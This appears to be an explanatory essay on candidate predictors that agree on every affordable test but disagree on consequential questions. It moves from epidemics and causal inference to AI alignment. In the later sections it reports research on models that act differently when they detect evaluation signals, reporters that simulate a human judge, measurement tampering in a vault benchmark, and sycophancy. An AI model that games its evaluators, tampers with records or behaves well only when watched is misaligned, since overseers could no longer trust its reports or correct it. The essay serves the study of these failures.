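# Candidate predictors that pass the same affordable tests but disagree on consequential questions

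## Questions that reality answers and questions it does not

A predictor is anything that gives answers, or probabilities of answers, to questions about the world, such as a trained machine-learning model, a scientific theory, a computer simulation or a human forecaster. When any of several predictors might be the accurate one, each is a candidate. The usual way to choose among candidates is to compare their predictions with what happened and drop those that were wrong. This works well for tomorrow's weather, but badly when the candidates agree on everything anyone can practically test and disagree about something that matters, such as how large an epidemic will grow. Testing then eliminates none of them, and whoever has to decide still has several incompatible answers.

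An affordable test compares a prediction with its outcome and is cheap, quick and safe enough to carry out. A question is checkable if people can observe its true answer at acceptable cost and risk, and in time for the answer to be useful. A question is consequential if a high-stakes decision depends on its answer, but a consequential question is not necessarily checkable.

### Testing as elimination

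The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of how evidence rules out candidates. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, which would cost $12. Six combinations remain, from ten apples and no oranges to five oranges and no apples. These form the surviving set, which is the set of candidates that the evidence so far has not ruled out. Adding up the bill a second time removes none of them, because they all predict the same total, but looking in the bag would remove five.

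Most predictions are not clear-cut. If a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and it rains, the rain counts against the forecaster but does not refute them. Probability theory handles this by giving each candidate a prior, which is the probability someone assigns it before considering the evidence, and a posterior, which is the probability they assign it afterwards. An outcome shifts belief towards the candidates that gave it a higher probability and away from those that gave it a lower one. If two candidates gave it the same probability, their relative odds do not change. In the extreme case, a candidate is eliminated because it ruled out something that then happened.

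A failed prediction also counts against every assumption used to make it, not only the theory under test. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point early in the twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and so found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly was not explained until general relativity. So eliminating a candidate requires some trust in instruments and background assumptions. The problem of tied candidates is separate and remains even if every instrument is sound.

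### How a question escapes checking

Some questions would take too many resources to settle. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. His first example in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) was the genetic effect of low-dose radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, raises the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase directly, at the 95% confidence level, would take about 8 billion mice.

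Proportionality is only one candidate. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the effect varies with the square of the dose. A parabola through the same point at 30 roentgens gives a rise at 150 millirems that is 200 times smaller than the straight line gives. Experiments at intermediate doses could distinguish a purely linear response from a purely quadratic one, but they could not rule out a curve that changes shape at the lower doses that concern regulators.

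Other outcomes are too rare to check predictions against. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by drawing a tree of component failures and combining the failure rates of the parts. Weinberg gave one in ten million per reactor per year as an example of such an estimate, and objected that nobody can prove the tree includes every way a reactor can fail. Checking the estimate directly would mean running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, over which it implies one accident and a rival estimate ten times as high implies ten. Under either estimate, 100 reactors running for a century would most likely have no such accident.

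Some outcomes are also too far in the future to observe. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, concluded that the Onkalo repository for spent nuclear fuel meets the safety requirements for an operating licence. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), the assessment covered at least 100,000 years and as many as a million. A hundred years of monitoring would cover a thousandth of the shorter period.

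Some trials are too dangerous or too hard to reverse. Injecting sulphur into the stratosphere every year might cool the planet, but it might also weaken the African and Asian monsoons. To distinguish the effect on rainfall from ordinary variation in the weather, a trial may have to be nearly as large and long as full deployment, which could threaten the food supply of about two billion people. Climate models also predict rapid warming if the injections stop abruptly.

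Counterfactual questions pose a different problem, because a larger budget does not help answer them. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, imagined a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then sits a test. The effect of the programme on that child is the difference between the child's score and the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard programme. Only one of the two scores ever exists, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can still estimate the average effect by giving the two programmes to carefully chosen groups of children and taking the difference between the groups' average scores. But they cannot determine the effect on the one child without assumptions that nobody can test.

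Some facts leave no trace. Turner (2015) illustrates this in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A ball dropped from anywhere on the rim of a bowl rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom, so someone who sees only the ball at rest has no evidence of where on the rim it started.

### Three epidemics that begin alike

The example of an epidemic is short enough to work in full. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use it as a warm-up before they turn to trained models. Their epidemic follows the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Write s, i and r for the three shares of the population, β for the transmission rate per day, and D for the average number of days that a person stays infectious.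 The shares then change as follows:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D

dr/dt = i/D

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i, which is exponential growth at the rate β − 1/D. Early counts of infected people therefore determine the difference between β and 1/D, but not either value. A disease that spreads quickly and clears up quickly can produce the same early curve as one that spreads more slowly but lasts longer.

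The size of the peak depends on a different combination, the product R0 = βD, which is the number of people that one infected person infects when everybody else is susceptible. Infections stop rising when βs = 1/D, that is, when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s). Starting from s = 1 with almost nobody infected, this integrates to i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0. Putting in s = 1/R0 gives the share infected at the peak:

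peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

The three candidates in the table all have an early growth rate of 0.1 a day, so infections double about once a week. The last column gives the early growth rate if a public-health measure halves β.

| Candidate | β | D (days) | β − 1/D | R0 | Share infected at the peak | Growth with β halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day infection | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% | −0.2 |
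| Ten-day infection | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 15% | 0 |
| Hundred-day infection | 0.11 | 100 | 0.1 | 11 | 69% | +0.045 |

For a city of a million people, the three candidates predict peaks of about 15,000, 150,000 and 690,000 simultaneous infections. They differ just as much on what halving transmission would do. The first epidemic would collapse, the second would hold level, and the third would keep doubling about every fifteen days. Health officials would need to know which candidate is right before choosing a measure, but they could not determine this from early case counts.

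The three candidates in this example are hard to tell apart early on, even with perfect data. Suppose that ten people in the city are infected on day 0 and that officials know the exact number of infected people every day. On day 23 all three candidates predict about 100, and their predictions differ by less than one person. The same problem can occur when the model is correct. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR equations, so realizability holds by construction, meaning that the true description is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. When they fitted β and D to the early part of the curve, two pairs of values matched the observations identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on the starting value of D. They call this underspecification, and in later experiments they look for it in trained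 models.

The two candidates' counts eventually diverge, because each epidemic uses up its susceptible people at a different pace. By day 46, with about 1,000 people infected, the two-day candidate's count trails the hundred-day candidate's by roughly 35. That gap would show in perfect counts but probably not in real ones. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) likewise concludes, in general terms, that noise should be much larger than any early signal that separates the parameters.

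Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, examined how long into an epidemic the model's parameters remain hard to estimate. Noise-free data determine both parameters in principle, but noisy data can leave them uncertain even at the peak. They simulated an epidemic with a true R0 of 3 in a population of 10 million, added random error to the daily numbers of new infections, and fitted the model to 1,000 such data sets. The estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, although the data extended to the peak, by which time more than half the population had caught the disease. The exact range means little, because they chose the error for illustration and it was large, with a standard deviation of about 30,000 cases a day. A more robust result is that the estimates lay along a line on which β and 1/D rise together and their difference barely changes.

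Epidemiologists face the same problem. An appendix to *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) considers an outbreak growing at 1/28 a day. It shows that R0 values of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, with infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days respectively, fit the early cases equally well, but the predicted epidemics later diverge in size. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) concludes that early data are a poor basis for forecasting the effects of an intervention.

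### Untested and untestable

Collecting more case counts is a slow way to separate the three candidates, but they also disagree about D, which can be measured in patients. The British study *Onset and window of SARS-CoV-2 infectiousness and temporal correlation with symptom onset* recruited contacts of people with confirmed COVID-19, had them swab themselves, and measured daily how much virus from the swabs would still grow in culture. Following a few dozen infections this way would easily distinguish two days from ten and ten from a hundred. Measuring D is therefore a discriminating test, meaning that at least two surviving candidates predict different results. D'Amour and colleagues note that the epidemic models behind real policy do rely on outside data of this kind, using viral dynamics in patients to inform D and contact patterns to inform β.

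So the peak was untested, but it looked untestable only to someone with nothing but case counts. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter replying to Weinberg in the same journal, objected to a similar confusion in his examples, which mixed inherently unanswerable questions with questions that are unanswerable only with current knowledge.

People can easily put a question in the wrong group. In 2005 Turner predicted that we would probably never know the colours of the dinosaurs, because fossilization seemed to destroy the evidence. Rival guesses about colour were at least weakly equivalent, meaning that the evidence then available supported them equally. There was also reason to think they were strongly equivalent, meaning that no evidence would ever favour one over another. Three years later Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers preserve melanosomes, tiny pigment-bearing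 structures whose shape correlates with colour in living birds. By 2010 palaeontologists could say that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* probably had chestnut to reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

Turner concedes the bet but does not conclude that the evidence always turns up in the end, because one success reveals little about how much of the past has been preserved elsewhere. That seems right, and whether evidence could turn up later depends on why a question can't be answered now. A cheaper method might one day replace an experiment on 8 billion mice, but no method will reveal what a child would have scored on a test after spending the same year in the other class.

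One remedy is to look for evidence that can still distinguish the candidates that passed the same tests, through better chosen tests, simulations, smaller cases or exposure in stages. Another is to accept that the evidence won't distinguish them and change how the decision is made, by declining to answer where they disagree, guarding against the worst outcome that a plausible candidate predicts, or choosing among them on grounds other than tests.

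## Why more data cannot separate some candidates

Bayes' rule shows exactly how far evidence can shift belief from one candidate to another. Call the candidates A and B and the data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under A divided by their probability under B. Suppose someone favours A by 3 to 1 and then observes something that had a probability of 20% under A and 10% under B. The odds rise to 6 to 1. If the probability had been 20% under both, the odds would have stayed at 3 to 1.

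The likelihood ratios from a series of observations multiply. If A and B give every observation the same probability, each ratio is 1, so odds that started at 3 to 1 are still 3 to 1 after a billion observations and still reflect only the person's initial opinion. A and B can make contradictory predictions about anything that nobody observes, because those predictions never enter the formula.

### How fast the odds move

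Suppose that A is true. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum, to which each observation z adds log [P(z | A) / P(z | B)]. The average of this quantity, weighted by how often each outcome occurs when A is true, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of B from A:

KL(A‖B) = Σ P(z | A) log [P(z | A) / P(z | B)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if A and B give the same probability to every outcome. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that each independent observation increases the log-odds in favour of the true theory by this divergence, on average.

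To illustrate the rate, suppose a coin is fair, candidate A gives heads a 50% probability, and candidate B gives it a different one. The last column shows how many tosses it takes for the expected log-odds to move from even to 100 to 1 in A's favour.

| B's probability of heads | Divergence per toss | Tosses needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | about 230 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | about 23,000 |
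| 50.1% | 0.000002 | about 2.3 million |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Each time B's error shrinks tenfold, detecting it takes about a hundred times as many samples. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang et al., 2026) proves a similar result for tests that compare the outputs of two AI systems. If the probabilities of the outputs differ by ε on average, some test can tell the systems apart with on the order of 1/ε² samples. Enough samples can therefore reveal even a small difference, as they can reveal rare failures. But if ε is zero, no test does better than guessing, whatever the sample size.

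Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior converges on the true theory as data accumulate. Their proof assumes independent observations, a countable set of theories and a prior above zero for the true one. It also assumes that no two theories give the same distribution over the observations, which excludes tied candidates. If another theory is tied with the true one, more data can still push the probability of all the others towards zero, but the two tied theories split the remaining probability in proportion to their priors.

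All this assumes that one of the candidates is true. If neither is, the log-odds between them drift at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences from the truth, which can be zero even when their predictions differ. For example, if a coin is fair and the two candidates give heads 40% and 60%, they are equally far from the truth. The log-odds then rise and fall without a trend, and a long run of data can make a Bayesian confident in one candidate for a while and later in the other.

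### Agreement about what everyone can see

People with very different priors often come to agree. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that under one condition they must, a theorem explained in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*. Suppose two people, P and Q, watch the same endless stream of data, and each has a probability for everything that might happen in it. If Q gives probability zero to everything to which P gives probability zero, then, with probability one according to Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the stream, however far ahead, shrinks to zero.

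The convergence can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially expects 11% heads from a coin and an optimist who expects 89%. The gap between them starts at 0.99. Averaged over 80 simulated coins drawn from the sceptic's prior, the gap was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. If the condition fails, the two may never converge. For example, if one person is certain that the chance of heads is 30% and the other is certain that it is 75%, neither ever revises their belief, and the gap stays at 1.

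A finite set of candidates meets the condition if it includes the truth and the truth has a prior above zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who starts from such a set will eventually forecast the stream as well as someone who knew the truth from the start. But the guarantee covers only events in the stream, which don't include the results of actions that nobody takes. Suppose two doctors work at a hospital that gives the same drug to every patient with a certain disease. They will come to agree on how many of next year's patients will die. But one may still believe that the drug reduces deaths while the other believes that just as many patients would die without it, and more records from that hospital won't resolve their disagreement.

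### A drug trial with two explanations

The doctors could settle their dispute by withholding the drug from some patients at random. But a randomised trial leaves other questions open. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a very large trial, half the patients who take the drug die, and so do half of those who don't. Two candidates explain this result. In both, the patients fall into two types of equal size.

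| Candidate | Type of patient | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug does nothing | Robust | Lives | Lives |
| Drug does nothing | Frail | Dies | Dies |
| Drug saves half and kills half | Saved by the drug | Lives | Dies |
| Drug saves half and kills half | Killed by the drug | Dies | Lives |

Both candidates assign a 50% chance of dying to a patient in either arm. Any list of outcomes for n patients therefore has probability (1/2)ⁿ under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a larger trial cannot change the odds between the candidates.

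The two candidates disagree about the probability that a patient who received the drug and died would have lived without it. If the drug does nothing, the patient was frail and would have died anyway, so the probability is 0. If the drug saves half of patients and kills the other half, it killed this patient, so the probability is 1. A court deciding whether the drug caused the death would need to know which candidate is right, but it could not find out even from a perfect trial with unlimited patients.

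### The causal hierarchy theorem

The drug example is an instance of a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. First-layer questions are about which things occur together, such as how many people who take a drug survive. Second-layer questions are about what would happen if someone intervened, for instance by giving the drug to everybody. Third-layer questions are counterfactual, about what would have happened to the same people if things had been different.

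In another of their examples, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it to the people it helps. The same records fit a model in which the drug has no effect on anybody and the patients who take it would have done better anyway.

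The causal hierarchy theorem is about structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from other variables and unobserved background factors. For almost every such model, knowing the exact probabilities that an infinite amount of data from one layer would reveal still leaves some question in a higher layer unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

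In exceptional cases, experiments do settle what would have happened under a different action. If everyone who takes a drug lives and everyone who goes without it dies, a trial reveals what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes more generally that experiments settle such questions in any fully deterministic model with finitely many possible states. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that language models are also an exception because of their unusual structure, at least for questions that condition only on the variable at the start of the causal chain. Real mechanisms are not random draws from a smooth distribution, so exceptions may be more common in practice than "probability zero" suggests, especially among machines designed to be predictable.

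The theorem also doesn't show how far apart the rival answers are. In one example, Bareinboim and colleagues build two models that agree on every observation and every experiment but differ by only 0.005 on a counterfactual probability, a gap that would change few decisions. In the drug trial, the answers are 0 and 1, which is the largest gap possible. They also warn against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of their chapter is about drawing conclusions at a higher layer by combining lower-layer data with partial knowledge of which variables affect which. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the lower-layer data.

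Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of a learner that relies on observation alone. Suppose two surviving candidates disagree about a share r of the possible interventions. The observations are the same whichever candidate is true, so the learner gives the same answers in both cases. Where the candidates disagree, each answer must be wrong in at least one case. The learner's error rate is therefore at least r/2 in one of the two cases, however many observations it has.

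The experimenters also trained image classifiers on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the number, so a network could get the right answer from either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the experimenters changed a single digit in an image, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which the colour-based labels disagreed with them. The edited images exposed this disagreement, which another 60,000 images of the original kind would not have done. Well-chosen interventions can separate such candidates as long as the true description is among them.

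### What a finite set of tests leaves open

A simpler argument does not involve causal models. Suppose a machine takes ten yes-or-no inputs, which have 1,024 possible combinations, and returns a yes or a no. If a tester checks 1,000 combinations and finds every answer correct, 24 remain unchecked, and 2²⁴ different rules, about 16.8 million, agree with all the answers so far. Each further check halves that number, so the tester could find the one correct rule by checking the last 24. A system that accepts a page of text has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all.

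Su and colleagues state that for any finite test suite and any system that passes it, a different system passes it in exactly the same way. The second system need only differ in a part that does not affect its behavior on the tested inputs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the indistinguishability set as all hypotheses about a system that predict the same results under a given evaluation. Passing the evaluation narrows the possibilities to this set but does not identify which hypothesis is correct.

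Whether adding more tests helps depends on why the remaining inputs are untested. Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish situations that the data source will eventually produce from situations that it never produces. More data of the same kind will fill only the first kind of gap. The hospital that treats everyone has the second kind, because its records will never include a patient who went without the drug.

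Even new kinds of test may not help in a case Santos-Grueiro describes. If a system complies whenever there are signs of an evaluation, it will comply on every new test that carries those signs. To show that such a system is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signals of an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged on prompts that meant the same thing but lacked the signals. Because Santos-Grueiro built the model for this purpose, the experiment is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces such systems.

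Computation also limits testing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of models differ on certain inputs, but no efficient tester can tell them apart.

All 16.8 million rules pass the thousand tests, but most answer arbitrarily on the remaining 24 inputs. That is a good reason to give them lower priors than a rule that is simple throughout. The choice among the rules then depends on the priors, and if those are wrong about the 24 inputs, the thousand passed tests will not correct them.

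### When ties are temporary

Philosophers of science have long debated whether evidence leaves rival theories tied, a problem they call underdetermination. In an influential 1991 reply, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that what counts as observable changes as people build new instruments, and that what a theory predicts depends on background assumptions that also change. A finding that two theories predict the same observations therefore applies to the present state of science, and later work may overturn it. A new instrument adds a new kind of observation, and the divergence between two candidates can be large on that kind even if it was zero on the old one.

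The drug trial supports this reply. Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, consider a trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They then add a survey of similar patients who chose for themselves whether to take it. If everyone in the survey survived, the drug must do something, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. If instead everyone who took the drug died and everyone who avoided it lived, the second candidate is ruled out, because it requires some patients who would live with the drug and die without it, and nobody in the survey fits that description.

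Here the survey separates two candidates that the trial could not, although researchers usually regard such surveys as weaker evidence than trials. This works only if patients respond to the drug in the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it, and if their choices reflect something about how the drug would affect them. If they had decided by tossing coins, both candidates would predict 10% deaths in the survey, so it could not separate them. With less extreme results, combining a survey and a trial may only narrow the range of possible answers.

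Pearl's book chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* gives another way to separate the two candidates. If each patient's response to the drug is a lasting trait, the researchers in the trial in which half the patients die could give the drug to patients who survived without it. These patients would survive again if the drug does nothing, but would die if it saves half of patients and kills the other half. One patient would be enough to tell the candidates apart, but someone who thought them equally likely would be accepting a 50% chance of killing that patient. For a headache drug, the same test would risk only an afternoon's headache.

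Some ties between candidates are permanent. Newton's mechanics predicts the same relative motions whether the whole universe is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant speed, an example that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made well known. If Newton's mechanics is right, no instrument could detect the difference. Nothing that anyone might want to do depends on the answer, so this case is easier to dismiss than that of the dead patient. The survey and the second round of treatment both rely on an assumption about how patients respond, and if that assumption fails, no instrument can recover what would have happened.

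So new instruments can separate candidates that disagree about something that still exists and that somebody can measure. A decision-maker also needs the result in time. In the epidemic described earlier, a study of how long patients stay infectious would separate the three candidates, but infections double about once a week. If the study takes four weeks, about sixteen times as many people will be infected by the time officials learn the answer.

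## Predicting the record instead of the truth

Any instrument, even a new one, can give wrong readings. Whenever a predictor learns from measurements, at least two candidates fit them. One predicts what is true, and the other predicts what the instrument will record or what a person checking the answer will accept. Both predict correct measurements equally well, so those measurements cannot separate them. They disagree when the record is wrong, as with a forged bank statement or an altered safety log, and those are the cases where a decision-maker most needs the truth.

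### Accessible and inaccessible information

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the term "inaccessible information" in 2020. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a machine-learning model trained on other accessible information also provides it. For example, a model that has learned to predict what happens in a day might also predict what happens in a month. All other information is inaccessible. Relying on a model is less dependable than checking directly, because candidate predictors that agree about tomorrow may disagree about next month.

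Anyone can learn what Alice will say by waiting and listening, but they can't learn what she is thinking that way. A model might represent Alice's thoughts in detail to predict her words, and still have no component that puts those thoughts into language. Similarly, the balance on a financial statement can differ from the money a person really has.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* explains the difficulty by imagining a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets accurately. They also want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can't reward the correct explanation, because they don't know the law of gravity, so they reward explanations that are short and plausible. They get a model that is good at sounding plausible. Christiano calls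 this the instrumental policy, in which the model gives whichever answer will score best on the trainer's checks. Extra checks, such as requiring answers to be consistent with one another, may not remove it, because a model that can predict the checks can also satisfy them.

Flint blames the way machine learning works. Developers choose a way of scoring models and search for a model that scores well, so they can't reliably find an honest model unless the score distinguishes honest models from dishonest ones. Flint would rather rely more on design, as engineers do with aeroplanes and microwaves. Christiano answered that search was working far better than design in AI, although AI systems might eventually become good designers. Another commenter objected that a system becomes partly opaque once it has learned from reading a book, even if its builders understand every part.

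Another objection is that the model may contain no law of gravity to extract. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of stars without Newton's laws, and a trained model could do the same for planets. Similarly, there may be no single correct description of what Alice is thinking. These objections are weaker when the fact is concrete and the model could hardly have made its prediction without working out that fact.

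### A vault, a camera and two reporters

The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict that video, the system must somehow have represented the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report such facts.

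The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the same internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with certainty. This training could produce a direct translator, which converts the system's own representation of the vault into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with whatever a human judge would conclude from the video and the actions.

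| What happened | Is the diamond there? | Judge's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training scenes resemble the first two rows, both reporters match every label and have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the training data includes a scene like the third, the translator is penalised for disagreeing with the judge's mistake. The simulator matches the judge in every row by definition, so labels from this judge can never favour the translator, and some would favour the simulator. If training does produce the translator, it must be for another reason, such as the translator being simpler or faster to compute.

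Better labels remove some bad reporters but not all. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. A human operator who deliberately exploits flaw 9 can label the scene correctly, while an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 gets it wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore makes errors in training. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, avoids those errors but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues find much the same problem when AI assistants help the judge. The training data then rule out imitations of weaker judges but not an imitation of the best judge available. They were looking for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so their counterexamples show that the strategies aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often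 training would produce a simulator.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this argument for systems that do as well as possible on the evaluator's feedback however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every such system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. In their example, a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the labels fit both "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct", and the two differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

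The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to training strategies that do not favour any system over an equally capable one, and it shows only that these strategies may produce a simulator. It would not cover a strategy that could favour honest systems on other grounds, perhaps by examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the harder case where the system's concepts have no human counterpart.

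### When the record of harm fails

A Bayesian who learns about harm from a log faces the same pair of candidates. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in what a log entry means. Under the truth theory, T, the log shows harm when harm has occurred, whereas under the record theory, R, it shows harm when the recording process has registered harm.

While recording works, the log shows harm exactly when harm occurs, so T and R give every observation the same probability and the odds between them don't change. When recording first fails, the log still contains whatever the recording process produced, so the new entry is distributed as R predicts. On average, the log-odds then move towards R by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of T from R for that entry.

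Suppose a chemical plant logs whether each shift had a leak. An analyst initially considers T, which predicts the truth, three times as likely as R, which predicts the record. After a thousand shifts with a working sensor, the odds are still 3 to 1 because T and R have made the same predictions. Then someone disables the sensor and a pipe bursts. Given those facts, T implies a 99% chance that the log will show a leak, and R implies a 1% chance. The log shows no leak. That result is 99 times as likely under R as under T, so the odds become 33 to 1 in favour of R. If the analyst then used R to judge actions, they would conclude that disabling the sensor prevents leaks.

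R predicts the log better than T does, and is the wrong theory only for someone who wants to know about leaks. T does worse because it assumes the log is infallible. A more careful theory could treat the log as a measurement that sometimes fails, predict the missing entry as well as R does, and still count the burst pipe as harm. The log's failure would not be evidence against this theory, but no entry in the log would favour it over R.

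Bengio and colleagues suggest acting before the first failure by keeping both theories under consideration. They retain a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all the theories ranked above it. If α is small enough, T and R will, with high probability, both be retained for as long as recording works. If T also counts tampering with the log as harm, a system that refuses any action that a retained theory rates as too dangerous could avoid even the first instance of tampering, even though R rates tampering as acceptable.

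In the plant, with α at 5%, T starts with a posterior of 75% and R with 25%, so both stay. After the sensor fails, T's posterior falls to about 3% and T drops out. The protection ends with that first failure, even if the system did nothing to cause it. The protection also works only if someone included T, with its view of tampering, among the theories at the start. Scientist AI, a proposed design for a system that is honest by construction, offers a partial answer to the same problem.

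### Experiments with tampered measurements

Researchers can study the problem by constructing cases where they know the truth and hiding it from the method they are testing. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), an early example, recreates the vault in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in the vault, and then a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. All three can be positive when the diamond is gone, for example if an equally hard rock has replaced it and earlier code has overwritten the other two checks.

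The training data included 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement was positive but the diamond was missing. The methods could use the measurements but not the truth about the diamond. For one method, the experimenters trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise programs whose measurements contradicted one another. They then used the probe to look for tampering in programs whose measurements all agreed.

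Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. But the simple baselines did better than the elaborate methods at judging whether a function was correct from a list of tests it had passed or failed. In a set of stories about an AI with a profit target, some probes trained on trusted examples ranked faked successes above real ones more often than not. A rule that fits the trusted cases can therefore do worse than chance on the others.

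Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to flag cases where a model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity on trusted data. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They concluded that the technique may be useful when little is at stake but probably needs further advances for high-stakes use.

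Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, told the model how good its evaluator was. If a model learns to imitate whichever evaluator the prompt describes, developers can describe an ideal one, and the model should then answer truthfully. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for endorsing a wrong answer varied, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description that never appeared in training. The model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training on the same kind of rewards without the descriptions.

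These are averages over nine training runs, and the model remained sycophantic in three of them. The rewards also made the task easier than the vault problem. Endorsing a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points and pointing out the error earned 1, so honesty earned more in the lower half of that range. The judge's labels in the vault never give the direct translator that advantage.

### Answers without labels

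Some researchers use no outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a language model to search for a coherent set of labels. The labels must follow simple logical rules, so two different answers to the same problem can't both be labelled correct. The model must also be able to predict each label from all the others, which favours labels that follow a single concept. On school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the true ones. The method was also 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts had a male author, compared with 60% for human annotators.

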